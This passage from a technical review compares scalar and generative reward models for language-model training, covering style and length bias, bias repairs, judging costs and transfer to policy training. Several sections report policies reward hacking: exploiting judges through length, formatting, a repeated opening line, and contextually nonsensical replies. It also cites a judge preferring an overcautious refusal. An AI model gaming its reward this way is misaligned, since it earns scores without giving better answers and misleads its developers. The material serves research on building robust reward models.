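The effects on RM-Bench were small. GRM's Hard accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6%, and FsfairX's fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. FsfairX still scored the longer answer higher about 63% of the time. In most cases the selected neurons were in the early layers, which fits the idea that reward models detect these cues before they process much meaning.

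*SteerRM* (2026) reports a similar concentration in early layers and a larger effect. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find and suppress the features that respond to formatting. Across six reward models, Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average and the overall score held steady.

### The limit of removing a style preference

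The repairs follow a pattern when compared with two simpler corrections that the April paper tested on FsfairX. One subtracts 0.001 points per character. The other, a length regression, estimates the part of the score that can be predicted from length alone and subtracts it. Each cell shows RM-Bench accuracy before and after correction.

| Repair | Backbone | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
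| Sum-to-zero term | Llama 3.1 8B | 88.4 → 81.9 | 74.0 → 72.5 | 47.8 → 55.7 | 70.1 → 70.0 |
| Reweighted pairs | Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 | 66.9 → 66.4 |
| Neuron intervention | Llama 3 8B | 88.4 → 89.0 | 75.7 → 75.7 | 49.8 → 49.0 | 71.3 → 71.2 |
| Length penalty | Llama 3 8B | 88.4 → 82.4 | 75.7 → 77.1 | 49.8 → 59.6 | 71.3 → 73.0 |
| Length regression | Llama 3 8B | 88.4 → 59.6 | 75.7 → 74.1 | 49.8 → 80.1 | 71.3 → 71.3 |

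Most gains on Hard pairs come with a loss on Easy ones. The invented scalar model that adds up to 1.4 points for style shows why. Without its style bonus, the correct answer leads by 1.0 point in all nine pairings, so accuracy would be the same on Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. A perfect repair therefore moves Easy and Hard accuracy to the Normal level without changing Normal accuracy. For the models in the table that level is 71% to 76%, so a repair that only removes the style bias can't raise Hard accuracy above it. The length regression exceeded this limit by reversing the preference, and FsfairX then scored 20 points lower on Easy pairs than on Hard ones.

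The best reasoning judges exceed 76% on Hard pairs because they find more errors. A scalar model can match them only by finding more errors too, as Skywork's models did with better data. The crude length penalty has the best average in the table, which shows that uncorrected models can still make some easy gains.

### Removing one cue can strengthen another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, raise the most serious objection to these repairs. If a developer stops rewarding one cue, a policy optimized just as hard for reward may shift to another cue that correlates with it. Length, confidence and flattery are correlated in answers, sometimes negatively. Eight language models, for example, wrote replies about 125 characters shorter when they sided with a Reddit poster whom other users had judged at fault.

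They tested this in May 2026 by training Llama 3.2 3B with Skywork's Llama 3.1 8B reward model and a length penalty:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100}$$

The length $n(y)$ is in tokens, so with $\lambda=8$ every 100 tokens subtracts 8 points. The team ran four random seeds at each of three settings, and the table compares the lowest and highest.

| Measure | No penalty | $\lambda=8$ |
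|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. Neither accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, nor the rate at which the policy gave in to users changed significantly. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained policy, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

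Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as pressure moving from length to confidence. Hedging adds words and reward models already score it lower, so a policy that drops it gets both a smaller length penalty and a higher reward. The result shows that a length penalty can harm a policy in ways that average length doesn't reveal. It is weaker evidence that the rise in confidence caused the harm, because confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points. Shorter answers may have left out material that helped the policy reach the right fact. The reward model also already marked down padded solutions to school maths problems, so adding a length penalty may have been an overcorrection.

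Their second experiment re-tested the length regression, along with a method that deletes a cue's direction from the hidden states, on five reward models. Each model picked the best of several answers to a prompt. The regression cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all AlpacaEval answers were pooled. Within single prompts, however, the four newer models then favoured shorter answers, three of them with a stronger length bias than before. On GSM8K all five favoured longer answers, and one model's picks became 3.6 points less accurate. The direction-deleting method did better and still improved results for four of the five models.

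The paper also proves that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can certify a repair, even with access to the true quality of every answer. The reason lies in the training objective. With drift penalty $\beta$, the best policy for a reward $r$ is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The effect of repairing a reward model also depends on the reference policy. Suppose a repair takes 1 point off every long answer and $\beta$ is 1. The odds that the trained policy gives a long answer rather than a short one then fall to 37% of what they were. The trained policy becomes concise and careful if the reference policy's short answers are mostly careful, but blunter if they are mostly blunt guesses. The repaired reward model scores the same on RM-Bench in both cases, because only the reference policy differs.

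A developer can tell the cases apart by training a policy on the repaired model and measuring the cues that the repair did not target. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias and found none that did this fully. The sum-to-zero experiment trained a policy, but its published results cover only length and win rate, so they don't rule out that its shorter answers might also be more overconfident.

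### Do generative models escape this problem?

The proof applies to any reward model that gives the training algorithm a number, such as a pairwise judge's share of wins, and Lamparth and colleagues explicitly include generative models. Telling a judge to ignore length also targets only one cue. It does nothing about the cheerful tone that GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic favoured in most paired comparisons.

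A reasoning judge may still have some protection, because if it checks the facts, it will mark down a short, confident, wrong answer to a trivia question. But it has to know the fact already, since written reasoning can't supply it. Lamparth and colleagues trained their policies only against a scalar model, so whether a generative judge would have prevented the loss on TriviaQA is an open question.

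### Scalar and generative models at 8 billion parameters

None of the simple fixes brings a scalar model close to the reasoning judges on Hard pairs without making it much worse on Easy pairs, so Skywork's models are the best scalar candidates. The best generative results at this size come from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, whose 8B model can judge with or without reasoning.

| Model | Preference pairs used | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
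|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Llama 3.1 8B (Skywork) | 26 million | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |
| Scalar, Qwen3-8B (Skywork) | 26 million | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
| Generative, Qwen3-8B, verdict only | 20,000 | 79.4 | 80.1 | 81.5 | 80.3 |
| Generative, Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 20,000 | 89.5 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 88.2 |

The Llama scalar model roughly ties with the reasoning judge on Hard pairs and beats it elsewhere, but the two have different backbones. When both are built on Qwen3-8B, the reasoning judge leads the scalar model by 17 points on Hard pairs and trails it by 2 on Easy ones, though it was trained on about 1/1,300 as many pairs. These comparisons include no strong generative judge built on Llama 3.1 8B. Liu, Zeng and colleagues list one reasoning judge with an 8B Llama backbone, J1-Llama-8B, which averages 73.4%.

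On JudgeBench, the scalar Qwen3-8B model scores higher than the generative one on knowledge questions (70.1% against 61.9%), ties with it on maths (82.1%), and scores lower on reasoning problems (67.3% against 77.6%) and coding (73.8% against 81.0%). Large amounts of data seem to help a scalar model recognise facts, while generating text seems to help a judge work through problems.

Other differences also affect the comparison. The scalar model reads one answer at a time, while the judge reads two. Annotators and much larger models helped label Skywork's data, whereas the judge's pairs came from a collection that included several thousand aimed at length bias. Each team also ran its own tests and may have averaged the results differently. INF-ORM scores 44.8% on Hard pairs in the *RM-R1* rankings and 54.0% in Skywork's. A rise of about that size would result from counting RM-Bench's two safety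 groups as separate domains, which the official code pools. On the pooled scale, Skywork's Qwen3 average of 82.6% would be nearer 80%, and its Llama average would still be above 90%. The judge's reported average of 88.2% has a similar problem, since its four domain scores average 85.9%.

The difference in training data is the hardest to correct for, because it favours the scalar model and nobody has trained a generative judge on Skywork's 26 million pairs.

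## What does generative scoring cost?

Skywork's scalar model and the reasoning judge from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* are two of the strongest 8B reward models on the Qwen3 backbone. Skywork's model needed a huge curated dataset but takes little compute to run. The reasoning judge needed far less data but uses far more compute for each judgement. The compute it needs to run depends on how many tokens it writes per judgement and how many judgements each prompt needs.

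### Tokens per judgement

Wu and colleagues timed their models on single judgements with and without reasoning.

| Backbone | Direct verdict | Reasoning first | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.5 milliseconds | 21.5 seconds | about 460 |
| Qwen3-8B | 117.5 milliseconds | 27.0 seconds | about 230 |

A language model reads its whole prompt in one forward pass, a single run through the network, because the hardware can process the prompt's tokens in parallel. Writing is slower because each new token needs its own pass, and these passes run in sequence. A direct-verdict model writes only one token, so it needs one forward pass, as a scalar model does. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the DeepSeek-distilled 32B RM-R1 writes about 1,100 tokens per judgement on RM-Bench. Almost all of the time generative scoring takes is therefore spent writing the reasoning, and switching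 from a number to a verdict token adds very little.

These timings are for one judgement at a time, and a server that handles many at once takes much less time per judgement. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran all 11,943 RM-Bench pairs through an 8B reward model that reads two answers and outputs a number. This took 518 seconds on four GPUs. Sending every pair to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, many at a time, took 5,642 seconds, or about half a second per pair. That is 11 times as long, rather than 230 times, but the comparison leaves out most of the hardware because DeepSeek-R1 ran on separate remote servers.

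### Judgements per prompt

Suppose the policy samples eight answers to a prompt, and each needs a reward. A scalar model scores them in eight passes, one per answer. A pairwise judge can compare every pair in 28 judgements, or 56 if it sees each pair in both orders to cancel position bias. It can also compare each answer with two anchors, which are fixed reference answers written in advance, for a total of 16 judgements.

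The table shows these counts multiplied by the 8B timings. It assumes that a scalar pass takes as long as a direct verdict, which slightly overstates the scalar model's time because the model reads only one answer per pass.

| Method, for eight answers | Judgements | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar scores | 8 | 0.9 seconds | |
| Two anchors | 16 | 1.9 seconds | 7 minutes |
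| All pairs, one order | 28 | 3.3 seconds | 13 minutes |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 | 6.6 seconds | 25 minutes |

Batching lowers all of these figures in practice, but the counts still determine how much computation the developer pays for.

In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues give general formulas for the two ranking methods. For $m$ sampled answers and $n$ anchors, the number of judgements is

$$N_{\text{all pairs}}=\frac{m(m-1)}{2},\qquad N_{\text{anchors}}=m\,n$$

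Wang and colleagues describe the all-pairs count as growing like $m\log m$, but it grows with the square of $m$, from 28 judgements for 8 answers to 120 for 16. Using $n$ anchors takes fewer judgements only if $n$ is below $(m-1)/2$, which means at most three anchors for eight answers. They call this the typical case, yet their main experiments use eight anchors for eight answers. That takes 64 judgements, more than twice as many as comparing all pairs. Anchors do save work with larger samples. For 32 answers, eight anchors take 256 judgements, compared with 496 for all pairs.

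Some of their runs also take a majority of eight votes on each comparison, which multiplies every count by eight. They assign the two answers to the "A" and "B" positions at random instead of judging each pair in both orders. This needs no extra judgements, but it turns a steady position bias into noise without removing it.

The measured training times are much closer together than the counts. All of these runs used 8B reward models and eight sampled answers per prompt:

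| Reward for the policy | Judgements per prompt | Training time in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 8 | 8.2 |
| Generative, one reference answer | 8 | 10.5 |
| Generative, all pairs | 28 | 13.2 |
| Generative, all pairs, eight votes | 224 | 15.2 |
| Generative, eight anchors | 64 | 10.6 |
| Generative, eight anchors, eight votes | 512 | 11.8 |

The slowest run took less than twice as long as the scalar run. Wang and colleagues hosted eight copies of the judge on eight GPUs and ran them while the policy trained, so a large part of the judging added little to the total time. Their judges also learned to reason from annotators' explanations, which may be shorter than the reasoning of Wu and colleagues' model.

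The anchor runs finished sooner than the all-pairs runs despite making more than twice as many judgements, which is hard to explain. Wang and colleagues credit preparing the anchors in advance, which took about an hour on 16 GPUs, but this doesn't reduce the number of comparisons with them. The table is good evidence that a generative judge is practical in a well-engineered training run, but weaker evidence about which ranking method needs less compute.

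### Reasoning only when the first verdict is uncertain

A developer can also cut the cost by having the judge reason about only some pairs. In Wu and colleagues' system, the model first gives a direct verdict on every pair. The software then computes two confidence measures from the probabilities behind that verdict. One, which they call intuition confidence, is the gap between the two possible verdicts:

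$$C^I=\big|\pi(\text{A})-\pi(\text{B})\big|$$

The other, token confidence, checks whether the model is also giving weight to tokens that are not verdicts:

$$C^T=-\frac{1}{20}\sum_{x}\log\pi(x)$$

The sum covers the 20 likeliest tokens other than "A" and "B". The less probability they have, the higher $C^T$ is.

The threshold for each measure is its average over the training pairs that the model judged correctly. For the 8B model, the thresholds are 0.642 and 15.1. If the confidence is too low, the software adds the word "tie" to the prompt and the model starts to reason. Reusing the computation from the first reading cuts the wait for the first token of reasoning from 94 milliseconds to 36, but the time saved is tiny compared with the time the reasoning takes.

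The paper's description of the rule doesn't match its results. As printed, the rule triggers reasoning only if both measures are below their thresholds. For example, if "A" has a probability of 0.90, "B" has 0.08 and $C^T$ is 13, the rule accepts the verdict without reasoning because the gap of 0.82 is above its threshold. This rule should trigger reasoning less often than either measure alone, and so save more tokens. In the paper's tests, however, each measure alone saved more tokens than the two together, on every benchmark and with both backbones. If those tests used the same thresholds, the results fit a rule that skips reasoning only when both measures are above their thresholds. That rule would send the example pair to reasoning.

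With the 8B model, selective reasoning gave the following savings. Latency is the average time per pair on one GPU processing one pair at a time.

| Benchmark | Latency, always reasoning | Latency, selective | Latency saved | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 21.2 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 44.0% | 39.1% |
| RM-Bench | 25.1 seconds | 16.3 seconds | 35.2% | 22.3% |
| JudgeBench | 32.1 seconds | 29.0 seconds | 9.5% | 6.2% |
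| Average | 26.1 seconds | 19.1 seconds | 27.1% | 22.5% |

Accuracy with selective reasoning averaged 84.3% across the three benchmarks, against 84.2% when the model always reasoned. But 19 seconds is about 160 times as long as a direct verdict takes, so selective reasoning makes a reasoning judge somewhat faster but still far slower than a scalar model.

The saving also depends heavily on the subject. On RM-Bench, the 4B model skipped reasoning for 83% of safety pairs but only 7% of maths pairs and 1% of code pairs. A developer training a policy mostly on code would save almost nothing with that model. The 8B model saved 21% of its tokens on code and 14% on maths.

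Wu and colleagues also counted the errors that reasoning could have fixed. In 1,523 of 14,632 pairs, the direct verdict was wrong and the reasoned one was right. The software sent 1,459 of these to reasoning, a capture rate of 95.8%. It sent 61% of all pairs to reasoning, and a random 61% would have caught about 61% of the fixable errors. The selection is therefore much better than chance, but much of the 95.8% comes from sending so many pairs to reasoning. Another table in the paper implies 1,803 fixable errors instead of 1,523. The two counts agree only for RM-Bench, where the capture rate is 95.2%.

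### CAMEL and uncertainty-triggered reasoning

CAMEL, which Zhu and colleagues built on Qwen3-14B, uses a single confidence measure, the logarithm of the odds between the two verdicts:

$$c=\left|\log\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})}\right|$$

The default threshold is 5, or odds of about 148 to 1. Anything less certain goes to a second stage, where the model writes a short reflection and gives a final verdict.

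In one RM-Bench pair, for example, the question was about F-centers, defects that give some crystals their colour. The wrong answer was polished but placed the electrons in cation vacancies instead of anion vacancies. CAMEL first chose this answer with a confidence of 1.62, or odds of about 5 to 1. That was below the threshold, so it generated a reflection that identified the error, then changed its verdict.

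A judge may just repeat its first verdict. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues used each training pair twice, once with "A" forced as the first verdict and once with "B", and rewarded only the final verdict. The judge therefore had to learn to correct a wrong first verdict.

Moving the threshold trades tokens for accuracy. The table shows CAMEL's results on RM-Bench:

| Threshold | Accuracy | Pairs with reflection | Average tokens written |
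|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.3% | 16.7% | 219 |
| 5 | 84.9% | 41.3% | 505 |
| 7 | 87.2% | 76.1% | 784 |

The token counts work out to about 1,300 tokens per reflection at a threshold of 3 and about 1,000 at a threshold of 7, so the least certain pairs need the longest reflections. Xu and colleagues similarly found that DeepSeek-R1 took about a fifth longer to judge pairs their small model was uncertain about than to judge the same number of random pairs. Selective reasoning therefore reduces compute by less than the share of pairs it skips.

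*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) uses agreement between answers, instead of probabilities, to decide when to reason at length. The model first answers five times without long reasoning. If at least four answers match, it returns that answer. Otherwise, it writes several chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model picks the best. On MATH, a set of competition problems, 58% needed no long reasoning.

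Xue and colleagues report a 62% cut in latency in their text, but their table shows a fall from 3.6 seconds to 2.2, which is 39%. They measured these savings on solving maths problems and give no token or latency figures for comparing answers. Their 32B model averages 79.2% on RM-Bench, almost identical to the 32B RM-R1 built on Qwen 2.5, which always reasons.

The other three systems have comparable figures for RM-Bench. The last column shows how much each system kept of the improvement that comes from reasoning on every pair.

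| System | Pairs with reasoning | First verdict only | Selective reasoning | Reasoning on every pair | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 64% | 80.3 | 87.9 | 88.2 | 96% |
| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | 41% | 74.8 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 76% |
| Xu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B with DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 68.0 | 81.9 | 88.1 | 69% |

CAMEL's 81.9% here comes from the paper's main results, which probably average the subjects differently than the threshold table does. All three systems keep a larger share of the improvement than the share of pairs they reason about, so uncertainty is a useful signal for choosing which pairs to reason about. But only Wu and colleagues' system comes close to full accuracy, and it reasons about nearly two thirds of the pairs.

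### Are errors caused by style confident ones?

All of these methods assume that a model is less confident when it is wrong, and style can break that assumption. The invented scalar model from the RM-Bench example prefers the wrong markdown answer to the concise correct one by only 0.4 points, so a confidence check would probably flag the pair as uncertain. If the model barely detected the error and gave the correct answer a lead of 0.2 for content instead of 1.0, the wrong answer would win by 1.2 points and the pair would be more likely to skip reasoning. A strong style preference combined with poor error detection therefore produces confident errors, rather than the uncertainty that a moderate preference produces on Hard pairs.

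Xu and colleagues published the most useful data on this question because they broke down their results by style and included a random control. Their system appears in the RM-Bench rankings as the Uncertainty-Router. The table gives its accuracy when it sends 44.1% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1.

| RM-Bench pairs | Small model only | Random 44.1% to DeepSeek-R1 | Most uncertain 44.1% to DeepSeek-R1 | All pairs to DeepSeek-R1 |
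|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.2 | 91.0 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| Normal | 72.0 | 81.3 | 86.9 | 91.3 |
| Hard | 44.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 78.9 |

Choosing pairs by uncertainty achieved 94% of the possible improvement on Easy pairs, 77% on Normal pairs and 60% on Hard pairs, compared with 56%, 48% and 42% for random choice. The advantage over random choice was smallest on Hard pairs, where style favoured the wrong answer. The style gap fell from 42.3 points to 28.3, while DeepSeek-R1 alone has a gap of 15.1.

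This pattern fits the idea that style errors are often confident, but it could also arise because the small model makes too many errors on Hard pairs for DeepSeek-R1 to recheck them all. The small model is wrong on 55% of Hard pairs, so if 44.1% of those pairs went to DeepSeek-R1, even a perfect selection could include only about 80% of the errors. On Easy pairs, where the small model is wrong 13% of the time, the same share could include every error. Xu and colleagues don't report how many pairs of each type their system sent to DeepSeek-R1, so we can't tell the two explanations apart.

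Xu and colleagues' uncertainty measure may also be poorly suited to this kind of error. It rises when a pair looks unlike the model's training data, not when the two answers have close scores. They chose it because a stronger judge can help with unfamiliar pairs, whereas close scores may reflect real disagreement among people. But a long, well-formatted answer with one false statement may look familiar to a model trained on chatbot answers.

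Confident errors are common in CAMEL's data, whatever their cause. On RM-Bench, 12.5% of the model's verdicts above the confidence threshold were wrong, compared with 37.3% of those below it. Because more verdicts fell above the threshold than below, about a third of all its errors were confident ones. When Zhu and colleagues forced the model to reflect on those 877 errors, it corrected 385. The other 492 would have remained even if the model had reflected on every pair.

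Zhu and colleagues list three recurring types of confident error: long chains of reasoning, excessive refusal, and subtle preferences for style and comprehensiveness. In one example of excessive refusal, a user asked how to demolish an old building on their own property. CAMEL preferred the answer that refused to help, with a confidence of 5.62, and forced reflection reinforced its choice. The paper doesn't report how many of the 877 errors belong to each type.

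Wu and colleagues' results look more reassuring. Their 8B model skipped reasoning on 41.4% of Easy pairs, 32.7% of Normal pairs and 33.7% of Hard pairs, and selective reasoning lowered Hard accuracy by only 0.4 points compared with always reasoning. But the model's direct verdicts already had almost no style gap, so there were few style errors for reasoning to correct. The result may not carry over to a judge whose direct verdicts favour long answers.

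Checking for agreement among repeated answers has the same weakness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested this on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the distinct cases for every experimenter who ran them. Some of the agreement came from the position of the options, since one model chose option D too rarely whatever it contained. The study tested question answering, not reward models, but a judge with a steady preference for the longer answer, or for whichever answer comes first, would also give the same verdict in all five of five runs.

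A developer could guard against this by using surface features to choose some pairs for reasoning, for example every pair with a large difference in length or formatting, however confident the first verdict was. None of these papers tests that rule. It would use more tokens, particularly early in training, when a policy's answers to the same prompt may vary widely in length.

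## Does robustness on fixed tests carry over to training a policy?

Most of the evidence so far comes from fixed pairs of answers. RM-Bench's pairs stay the same whatever the reward model prefers, so a style preference lowers accuracy only on pairs where the worse answer has the preferred style. Training is a harder test because the policy's answers change in response to the scores. After enough rounds, a preference that affected only a few test pairs can influence almost every answer.

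The invented scalar model from the RM-Bench example adds 1 point for correct content and 1.4 points for long text with markdown, and it averages 88.9% on its test pairs. By the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty $\beta$, training with $\beta=1$ multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1}\approx 2.7$ and the odds of a long markdown answer over a concise one by $e^{1.4}\approx 4.1$. Halving the penalty squares both factors, to 7.4 and 16.4. Style is also easier to change, since a policy can add bullet points to any answer but may be unable to solve the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking, in which a policy earns higher scores without giving better answers.

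Accuracy on fixed pairs also hides the direction of a reward model's errors. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, show why this matters for DPO. Let $\Delta$ measure how far the policy, compared with its reference model, has moved towards the better answer in a pair and away from the worse one. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ if the judge labels the pair correctly and $-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ if it doesn't. Because $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$, the slopes of the two losses differ by

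$$\nabla\ell_{\text{wrong}}-\nabla\ell_{\text{right}}=\beta\,\nabla\Delta$$

Each wrong label therefore pushes the policy away from the better answer, in a direction that depends on the pair. Suppose two judges each mislabel 20% of pairs, so both score 80% on a fixed test. If one judge's errors are scattered, their pushes mostly cancel, but if the other errs only when the worse answer is longer, its errors all push the policy towards longer answers and add up.

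### Verdict probabilities as rewards

In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues tested whether their 3B generative model's lead over a scalar model on fixed pairs carries over to policy training. They trained a Llama 3.1 8B policy with each model, using the probability of the verdict as the reward for the generative one. They evaluated both policies on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge to compare a policy's answers to 805 requests with GPT-4's and adjusts the win rate for length. The adjusted win rate was 31.4% for the policy trained with the generative model and 30.5% for the one trained with the scalar model.

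The next table shows the results with 8B reward models. The policy reasoned before answering, and the reward models saw only its final answers.

| Reward for the policy | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench (chat) | MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar score | 33.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Verdict probability after reasoning | 35.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
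| Verdict probability without reasoning | 35.1 | 50.1 | 52.9 | 43.6 |
| Wins against the other sampled answers | 38.7 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

Using its verdict probabilities after reasoning, the generative model led the scalar one by 2.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and trailed it slightly on the other three tests. Removing the reasoning made little difference.

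Wang and colleagues blame probability collapse, in which a verdict's probability ends up close to 0 or 1 after the judge reasons. For a judge that reads one answer at a time and reasons before its verdict, they found probabilities below 0.1 in 42.3% of cases and above 0.9 in 46.0%.

Collapsed probabilities lose information that the training algorithm needs. These runs used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and rescales each reward relative to the group's mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$:

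$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Suppose four answers, from best to worst, get probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.02. Their rescaled rewards are 1.01, 0.99, −0.99 and −1.01, so the algorithm treats the best two answers almost identically. If the reward is instead the number of other answers that each one beats (3, 2, 1 and 0), the rescaled rewards are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and the gap between the best two answers is much larger.

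Counting wins spaces the scores the same way whether the four answers differ greatly or hardly at all, a drawback the paper doesn't discuss. If the answers are equally good and the judge breaks ties by length, the longest one gets the full 1.34. GRPO's rescaling can likewise stretch small differences between a scalar model's scores, because it divides by their standard deviation, which is small when the scores are close.

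Rewards built from rankings still trained better policies. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 35.8% with verdict probabilities to 41.3% with anchors and eight votes, although the second method takes 512 judgements per prompt instead of 8. To check whether the extra judging explained the gain, Wang and colleagues gave the probability method the same number of judgements, using 3B reward models. It scored 32.8% with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, compared with 36.4% for wins among the sampled answers and 35.8% for wins against anchors. Most of the improvement therefore came from how the verdicts were combined.

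The experiment doesn't show that ranking rewards help only generative models, because Wang and colleagues didn't try ranking a scalar model's scores, which would take no extra compute. They also kept the checkpoint that did best on validation prompts, so if a policy improved and then began to exploit its judge, the results would show only the improvement. AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for length but not for formatting or tone, and the paper doesn't report answer lengths.

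### Direct-verdict and reasoning judges in creative writing

Probability collapse can't explain every case in which a judge's ranking ability fails to carry over to training, because the failure also occurs when training uses only the verdicts. Raychev and colleagues trained Qwen3 policies to write short stories with online DPO. At each step, the current policy writes two stories per prompt, the judge compares them in both orders, and a DPO update moves the policy towards the winner. If the two verdicts cancel, the software drops the pair.

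Stories have no correct answer, so the team needed a reference judge. They trained a 32B direct-verdict model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The team used its verdicts to train smaller judges of 0.6B to 14B and later to rate the trained policies. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison.

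On fixed pairs, reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often than direct-verdict judges of the same size. At 4B, training raised the reasoning judge's agreement from 60.0% to 83.2%. But when the judges were used to train a policy, the direct-verdict judges did better in seven of eight matched settings. The table shows their lead in the policy's peak rating.

| Policy | Judge | Lead of the direct-verdict judge | 95% interval |
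|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, so the reference judge would prefer the direct-verdict run's story about two times in three. The intervals come from resampling the stored comparisons, so they don't cover the variation between training runs, which could be large.

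With a 4B policy and 4B judges, the direct-verdict run peaked at 961 and the reasoning run at 803 in a separate rating that also included untrained judges. Between steps 320 and 460, the reasoning policy's rating by the reference judge then fell from 803 to 501, while its rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The decline would not have been visible from the training reward alone.

The ratings are too noisy to rank the final policies. A policy trained with an untrained reasoning judge was ahead at step 460, with a rating of 542, but at step 450 it had trailed 414 to 577.

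Under the 4B reasoning judge, the 8B policy peaked first, at about step 130, followed by the 4B policy at about step 320 and the two smaller ones near the end of training. This may be because more capable policies find a judge's weaknesses faster, although the study doesn't identify those weaknesses. A judge's accuracy was also a poor guide to when to stop training the judge. A 4B reasoning judge saved after 250 training steps, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the version saved after 300 steps, with 82.3%.

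These results depend heavily on the reference judge, a direct-verdict Qwen3 model. It might favour policies trained by judges like itself, although it agreed more with the reasoning judges on fixed pairs. Raychev and colleagues suggest that judges may fall back on their original preferences on unfamiliar text. If so, two direct-verdict models could share those preferences on the policy's stories but not on Reddit's. The researchers haven't tested this, but they did have another model, Qwen3-235B, compare the best policies from two of the settings. It preferred the direct-verdict run's stories in 42 of 80 comparisons (17 of 40 with 4B judges and 25 of 40 with 14B judges), close to an even split.

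The reversal could come from the reasoning or from the training method, since the direct-verdict judges learned from labelled examples and the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct verdicts. The study didn't test a scalar model, so it can't show whether one would have done better or worse than either kind of judge.

The study does not measure surface cues directly either, but it reports one. In the setting with a 4B policy and 4B judges, 94% of the stories from the direct-verdict run's peak shared the same opening line. The reference judge still rated that policy higher than the reasoning run's. A learned judge can therefore give a good rating to a policy with a habit that any reader would notice after a few stories.

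### Two accounts of length

Developers who have tracked response length during training disagree about whether generative reward models prevent it from growing. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 32B companion chatbot for emotional conversations. They trained two reward models on the same preference data and compared them: WorldPM, a 72B scalar model, and a 32B reasoning judge.

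WorldPM was more accurate on fixed pairs, scoring 98.0% on data like its training set and 78.3% on answers from another model. The reasoning judge scored 93.3% and 69.0%, though it got a point only if it chose correctly with the answers in both orders. In reinforcement learning, WorldPM failed under two training algorithms, with the policy's answers growing to the maximum length within a few steps. In the run with the reasoning judge, answer length did not spike and reward rose steadily.

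The team traced the failure to WorldPM's training data, in which the chosen answers were usually longer than the rejected ones. The reasoning judge had learned from the same data, so the data alone can't explain the difference. Part of the difference comes from how the team computed the reward. The reasoning judge compared each answer with a reference answer and gave 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, while the team at first used WorldPM's raw score as the reward. When the team had WorldPM compare answers with the same references, reward hacking began after about 4,000 samples instead of 3,000. Switching from continuous to win-or-lose rewards delayed it further.

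The runs also differed in more than the reward model. The run with the reasoning judge included a second reward for sounding human, which may have discouraged long replies in casual chat. WorldPM's runs may not have had this reward.

That second reward came from another generative judge, and an early version of it also failed in training. The team had built a hard test from the strange outputs of a policy that had learned to fool an off-the-shelf judge. A judge that read only the reply caught 90.6% of these outputs, while one that also read the preceding conversation caught only 31.3%. But in training, the policy exploited the reply-only judge by writing natural-sounding lines that made no sense in context, and the team kept the judge that read the conversation despite its lower test score.

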